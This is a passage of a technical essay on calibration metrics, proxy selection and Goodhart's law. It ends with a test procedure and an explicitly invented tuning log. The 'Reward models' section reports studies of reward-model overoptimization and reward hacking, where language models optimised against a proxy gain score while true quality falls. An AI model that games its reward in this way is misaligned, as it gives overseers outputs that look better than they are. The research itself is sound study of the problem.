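These results are stronger evidence for the new metrics than the benchmark results are, because the researchers didn't draw the payoffs from their own prior. But both tasks closely resemble the decisions the metrics are based on. The bandit experiments showed that joint forecasts matter in a sequence of decisions where each result informs the next. None of the three case studies tests such a sequence.

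### Calibration for users with unknown costs

Because costs vary between users, some theorists propose making forecasts that nobody loses by trusting, so that the forecaster doesn't have to guess the costs. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example of what a good Brier score fails to guarantee. An event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always gives it a probability of 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5.

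A user can bet on the event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the opposite side. He earns 0.3 per round if he follows the forecaster, but 0.4 if he trusts the constant forecast of 0.5 and so always bets on the event. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper score rules out such cases.

This forecaster's NLL is infinite, so checking it would have exposed her. But a better NLL doesn't always lead to better decisions. Forecaster B has a much better NLL than forecaster A, who always forecasts 0.5, yet at a threshold of 0.05, decisions based on B's forecasts have an average loss of 0.05, compared with 0.025 for A's.

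If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a user with no other information can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities, whatever the payoffs. If they are only nearly calibrated, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a user who trusts them and has payoffs between −1 and 1 loses at most four times the ECE per round, compared with trusting a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest such loss over all these users. It can be zero even for miscalibrated forecasts, for example when the forecast is 0.75 before every event and 0.25 before every non-event.

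Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter comparison. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if someone recalibrated the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but a user who takes an umbrella at 50% or more loses nothing, because recalibration wouldn't change any of his decisions. A user with a threshold of 30% would carry an umbrella on all the 40% days for no good reason. In general,

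ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

A low ECE therefore limits the harm to every user, but a high ECE may not matter. Smooth calibration error gives no comparable guarantee, as shown by the earlier example of the forecaster who said 0.49 and 0.51.

These guarantees compare a user's results only with what he could achieve using the same forecasts or a constant. A's forecasts and both medical tests have a calibration decision loss of zero, yet choosing the wrong test leaves patients much worse off. Calibration makes a forecast safe to trust, but a hospital can't use it to decide which of two calibrated forecasts to buy.

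### Assumed costs

Choosing between calibrated forecasts requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, and a metric built on that judgment is also a proxy. A company selling the specific test could defend weighting all thresholds equally and report the Brier score, which ranks its test first, while a competitor could defend the Beta(2, 10) weights, which rank the competitor's test first. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a badly or strategically chosen prior can change the rankings without readers noticing. They ask researchers to state the prior, repeat the comparison with a different one, use at least two kinds of decision, and keep reporting NLL, the Brier score and ECE.

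Vickers and colleagues answer the complaint that thresholds are unknown by pointing out that nobody can use a model without one. A forecast of 40% risk doesn't help a doctor decide if she can't say whether 40% is high or low. Once a hospital has agreed on a range of thresholds, it can read the decision curve across that range to see whether one model is best throughout, instead of averaging over the thresholds. If the curves cross inside the range, as they do at 20% for the two cancer tests, the choice depends on how the hospital weighs the harms of different errors, which no score can determine.

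## Why selecting on a proxy misleads, and how to test for it

Choosing a model by any score, including one built on carefully chosen costs, makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 100 settings of a model, such as different learning rates and amounts of regularisation, and keeps the one with the best score. Each score has two parts:

score = quality + error.

Suppose a developer scores 100 settings and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of quality, which is the property the developer wants, and error, which is everything else that moves the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have a variance of 2. The best of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average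 only half of that 3.55, about 1.77, is quality.

Selection still helped, since a random pick would have gained nothing. Perfect knowledge of quality would have gained 2.51.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables. The real share of a high score is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

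If the error is all sampling noise, four times as much selection data cuts its variance to a quarter. The share of the winner's lead that is real then rises to 80%, and the winner is 2.24 better than average. This share tends to fall late in tuning, because the remaining settings are almost equally good. With a quality variance of 0.25 and the original error variance of 1, only 20% of the lead would be real.

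Fresh data exposes only the part of the error that comes from luck with the selection data. If the error is all luck, the winner's score drops from about 3.55 to an average of 1.77 on new data. If it is all proxy mismatch, for example because the score rewards forecasts that hide information, the winner scores about 3.55 again. If each source contributes half of the error variance, the new score averages 2.66, which is still 0.89 too high. Detecting that remaining error requires a different measure.

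### How often tuning overfits

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for the effect of luck in seven large collections of tuning runs, all with separate test scores. They define overtuning as ending with a setting that does worse on test data than one the search had preferred earlier. They left out runs that barely improved on the starting setting. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and in about 10% the final setting did worse on test data than the starting one.

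They then analysed 14,400 runs of 500 random settings each. More data and repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, made overtuning rarer and milder. Tuning on log loss instead of accuracy made overtuning slightly more likely, but less than half as large when it happened. Tuning on AUROC roughly doubled the odds of overtuning compared with accuracy. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that the problem may appear only after many settings have been tried, so its absence in a short search is weak evidence that a long one will avoid it.

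These studies compare a score with the same score on new data, so they can't detect proxy mismatch.

### Goodhart's law

The wider problem is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

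Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the example of the 100 settings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for. Among ordinary image classifiers, a lower ECE may well go with more useful confidence, but the lowest ECE on ImageNet came from giving every picture the same confidence.
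- In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. Widening a posterior to raise its test log-likelihood is an example.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the measure. For example, a vendor who knows that a hospital buys on the Brier score can tune a test for thresholds that no surgeon uses.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, by applying Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the share of its variance that comes from real quality. If that share is the same for every setting, the correction fixes the developer's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if quality has a variance of 1,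 a score of 3.0 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 2.0 and becomes the better choice.

### When more selection stops helping

How far selection can go depends largely on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep only the options whose score exceeds a threshold m, then raise the threshold and follow the average quality of what is left. If quality and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, that average is approximately

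m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for high thresholds. With equal variances and no covariance the factor is one half, as for the 100 settings, so quality keeps rising with the score.

The correlation between score and quality still falls to zero among the surviving options. In the example, it is 0.71 over all settings but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In practice, a developer can choose among the top few settings on other grounds and lose little.

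They assume that quality varies more than the error does. Without this assumption, harder selection can lower quality even when neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. For example, with quality variance a = 1, error variance b = 4 and covariance c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25. The score and quality are then negatively correlated (−0.35) even before selection, which a simple plot of score against quality across many settings would show.

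Other distributions give less favorable results. The table combines theirs with those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that quality and error are independent in the cases shown here.

| Quality | Error | Average quality as selection gets harder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, possibly correlated with quality | Keeps rising, if quality varies more than error | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
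| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises to a ceiling below 1 and stays there | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger when quality is low | Falls to 0, the lowest possible value | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

Power-law errors do harm because the average amount by which they exceed a given level grows in proportion to that level. For one such distribution, errors above 3 average 4 and errors above 30 average 40. A low-quality option needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold, so when it passes, it tends to overshoot by more. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor options.

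In the last row, average quality can drop steeply. It is 1 without selection, but with one choice of the error distribution, it falls to about 0.14 among options that score above 10 and about 0.003 among those that score above 20. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes it fall faster in this example, because of how the error depends on quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for broader classes of distribution. If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper bound, harder selection raises the average true value without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the average returns to its level without selection. They add that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

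Selecting the top scorers on a proxy can mislead even when the proxy correlates highly with the true score. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a correlation of 0.99 is too low for selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how habit-forming its content is. Across 100,000 versions, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986.

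### Reward models

The best-known experiments on this come from language models, which developers often train against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could measure the true score without collecting human ratings, and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

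For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000. Independent normal error can't explain the fall, since under it the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart: the selected answers no longer resembled those the proxy had learned from.

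The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern persists in methods that train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

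√(min(log M, K)).

This has the same form as the expected maximum of n normal draws, which grows roughly as √(2 log n). In Aouad and colleagues' theory, optimising beyond K ≈ log M has no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the square root. √(log M) rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. They did not test human preferences or retrain a language model.

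### Which assumptions hold for uncertainty scores

The normal model fits the sampling error of a Brier score well because the score averages numbers between 0 and 1 over a few thousand cases. This error makes the winner's score look better than it should, but it doesn't by itself make harder selection harmful.

NLL is more prone to extreme values. For a classifier, these are always bad scores, and one confident mistake can eliminate a good model. Gaussian NLL has no lower limit, so it can also be extremely good. If the selection data contain near-copies of training cases, a network that predicts them almost exactly with a tiny variance can get such a score, and it will be selected. Gaussian NLL is the uncertainty score most exposed to the harmful cases in the table.

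The assumption that the proxy's error is independent of quality is the hardest to defend. ECE's error is most favorable for the forecasts that contain the least information, so error and quality are linked much as in the last row. However, ECE can't fall below zero, which limits how extreme the scores get.

The errors in the 100 settings' scores are also correlated, because neighbouring learning rates produce similar models and the developer scores all of them on the same cases. Luck that raises every score equally doesn't affect which setting is chosen. The winner's excess is therefore usually smaller than it would be if the 100 errors were independent.

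Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit. Someone tuning a forecasting model has an easier option, which is to measure a second property during tuning.

### A test procedure

1. Before tuning, write down the property the forecasts need. "Good uncertainty" is too vague to test, whereas "90% of deliveries arrive within the stated window" is not.
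2. Divide the data into three parts, for fitting the model, for selecting settings (and any recalibration), and for reporting. Leave the reporting data alone until the choice is final.
3. Pick a score for selection and keep at least one measure of the wanted property out of it.
4. Record both as tuning proceeds, and plot one against the other.
5. On the reporting data, compare models by paired differences with bootstrap intervals, before and after giving each model the same recalibration.
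6. Check the measures on simulated data with known probabilities.

A proper score is a sensible default for selection. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) selects by validation NLL because strong smoothing can lower ECE while making accuracy and NLL worse. Selecting by NLL can mean accepting a higher ECE, so the study also reports ECE, accuracy and the Brier score. Splitting the data leaves less for tuning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer cite a large experiment in which setting aside an extra set just to pick the winner made the final model worse for this reason. The reporting set is still necessary for an unbiased estimate, but with little data it makes sense to use cross-validation for the other two parts.

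For step 4, *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, offers two running statistics. One is the correlation between the proxy and the true score over a moving window, which should stay near 1. The other is a regret gap,

rise in proxy − α × rise in true score,

with α fitted on the first tenth of the run, when the two presumably still move together. In tuning, the measure kept out of selection would take the place of the true score. The correlation needs careful reading, though. It also falls in the benign case, and once both quantities have settled it reflects mostly noise. The plot itself is safer.

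Pairing the models on the same test cases makes step 5 much more precise. Suppose the NLL on single cases has a standard deviation of 0.8 for both models, and their losses have a correlation of 0.95 because the same cases are hard for both. With 2,000 cases, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.025 if each model gets its own test set, but 0.006 if both use the same one. Each bootstrap repetition draws 2,000 of these cases with replacement, computes both models' measures on the draw, and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences from a thousand repetitions form the bootstrap interval. The same method works for AUROC and coverage. It doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE, and it ignores variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training with several random seeds.

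The recalibration in step 5 can change which model scores better. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), one type of network had lower raw ECE on one of two datasets, but the average order reversed after the researchers fitted a separate temperature for every model and training run. Which result is relevant, raw or scaled, depends on whether the model will be recalibrated before use.

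Step 6 is necessary because real data don't reveal the true probabilities. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar worked with real data, they had to tune their search for hidden miscalibration on a proxy, the Brier score after correction. A simple check is to draw artificial outcomes from a model's own forecasts and compute each measure on them. This shows what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a sample of that size. Lane describes a more general version, consistency resampling, which draws the outcomes from an estimated calibration curve. He also notes that with enough data any real model will fail a significance test for perfect calibration, so the size of the miscalibration matters more than the p-value.

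### An invented tuning log

The figures in this example are invented. A delivery company trains a network to predict each parcel's travel time as a mean and a standard deviation, and selects settings by Gaussian NLL on 2,000 parcels. The dispatcher uses the 90% intervals to promise customers a time window and the standard deviations to decide which parcels to watch. The developer therefore tracks coverage and AUROC as well, but doesn't use them to select settings. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen parcel from the 20% with the largest errors has a larger predicted standard deviation than a randomly chosen parcel from the other 80%. Each row describes the setting with the best NLL so far.

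| Settings tried | NLL | RMSE (hours) | AUROC | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 2.35 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 30 | 1.85 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 60 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 0.75 | 79% |

NLL improves throughout, but AUROC stalls after 30 settings and coverage falls in every row. Correlating each measure with NLL improvement over the whole log would have revealed only the coverage problem. The correlation is −0.94 for coverage, which clearly signals a problem, but +0.95 for AUROC, because the early gains hide the later stall.

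The developer uses 2,000 reporting parcels to compare the final setting with the one chosen after 10 tries. NLL is 0.19 lower (95% interval 0.16 to 0.22), so the improvement is real and statistical overfitting can't explain the pattern. AUROC is 0.003 higher (−0.014 to 0.020), which is compatible with no change. Coverage is 8.4 percentage points lower (6.8 to 10.0), at 79%, so about one parcel in five would arrive outside the promised window instead of the intended one in ten. When the developer simulates outcomes from the network's own forecasts, coverage is between 88.7% and 91.3% in 95% of the simulations, far above the observed value.

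NLL could still improve because the predictions became more accurate, as RMSE shows, but the stated standard deviations shrank even faster than the errors. On the selection data, the developer finds that multiplying every standard deviation by 1.3 restores coverage to 90% and lowers NLL to 1.68. The same kind of correction leaves the earlier setting at 1.95, so going back to it would be a mistake. AUROC stays at 0.75, since multiplying by a constant can't change which parcels rank as most uncertain. Giving the dispatcher a better watch list would require training the network differently or giving it more information about the parcels.

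### Where the test can fail

A second measure that shares the first one's error cannot reveal that error. In the example of the 100 settings, suppose a second score has the same quality term and an error whose correlation with the first error is r. The winner's second score then averages 1.77 × (1 + r). This equals the winner's average true quality when r = 0, but when r = 1 the second score is as inflated as the first. If the fault is constant confidence, checking a low ECE with another calibration measure is close to the r = 1 case. The regression benchmark found two groups of measures that mostly agree within each group, which suggests using one measure from each.

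The complementary measure can also mislead. Heiss and colleagues construct a case where models must give sets of labels that contain the right one at a given overall rate, and smaller sets score better. A model with incorrect probabilities beats the true probabilities, averaging 6.6 labels per set against 9.8, because it covers a common, easy group too often and a rare, hard group far too seldom. NLL correctly favors the true probabilities, at 1.09 against 1.57. Someone who tuned on NLL and then checked coverage and set size would wrongly conclude that NLL had failed.

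Once a measure enters the objective, it becomes a proxy too. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes how tuning on AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. The researchers switched to a combined score,

0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE).

This is a reasonable fix, but it can also be exploited. A model with an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.35 scores 0.68, while a model that always reports the same confidence, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0, scores 0.70. The researchers guarded against this by also requiring that a model beat chance on both right and wrong answers.

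Combining measures improves selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest it to weaken Goodhart's law, and averaging two scores with independent errors would raise the quality of the top-scoring setting out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.05. But once the developer has used both measures for selection, neither is left as an independent check. The delivery company has this problem as soon as it corrects its intervals to fix coverage. Overall coverage will then look good almost automatically, so the company should next check something else, such as coverage for rush orders alone.

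Tracking many measures also lets researchers choose afterwards which ones to publish. Lane counted 82 major calibration measures, with about ten new ones a year since 2017. If a new method is no better than the old one, a 95% interval on any one measure will still wrongly show an improvement 2.5% of the time. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one such result is 40%, and with 82 it is 87%. Real measures overlap, so the true figures are lower, but a paper that reports three favourable measures out of an unknown number is weak evidence that the method is better. Researchers can remove most of this freedom by naming the measures before tuning and then publishing the results for all of them.

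Finally, two measures can disagree even when nothing has overfitted. The gap may be noise, which the paired intervals will show, or the measures may assess different things, as with raw and recalibrated ECE. The ultrasound study argues against treating the quality of uncertainty as a single property, and found that its conclusions about unfamiliar images depended on how the researchers defined the test. If someone uses a model only to rank parcels by risk, a real drop in its coverage would not matter, but nobody could tell that without the written statement from step 1.
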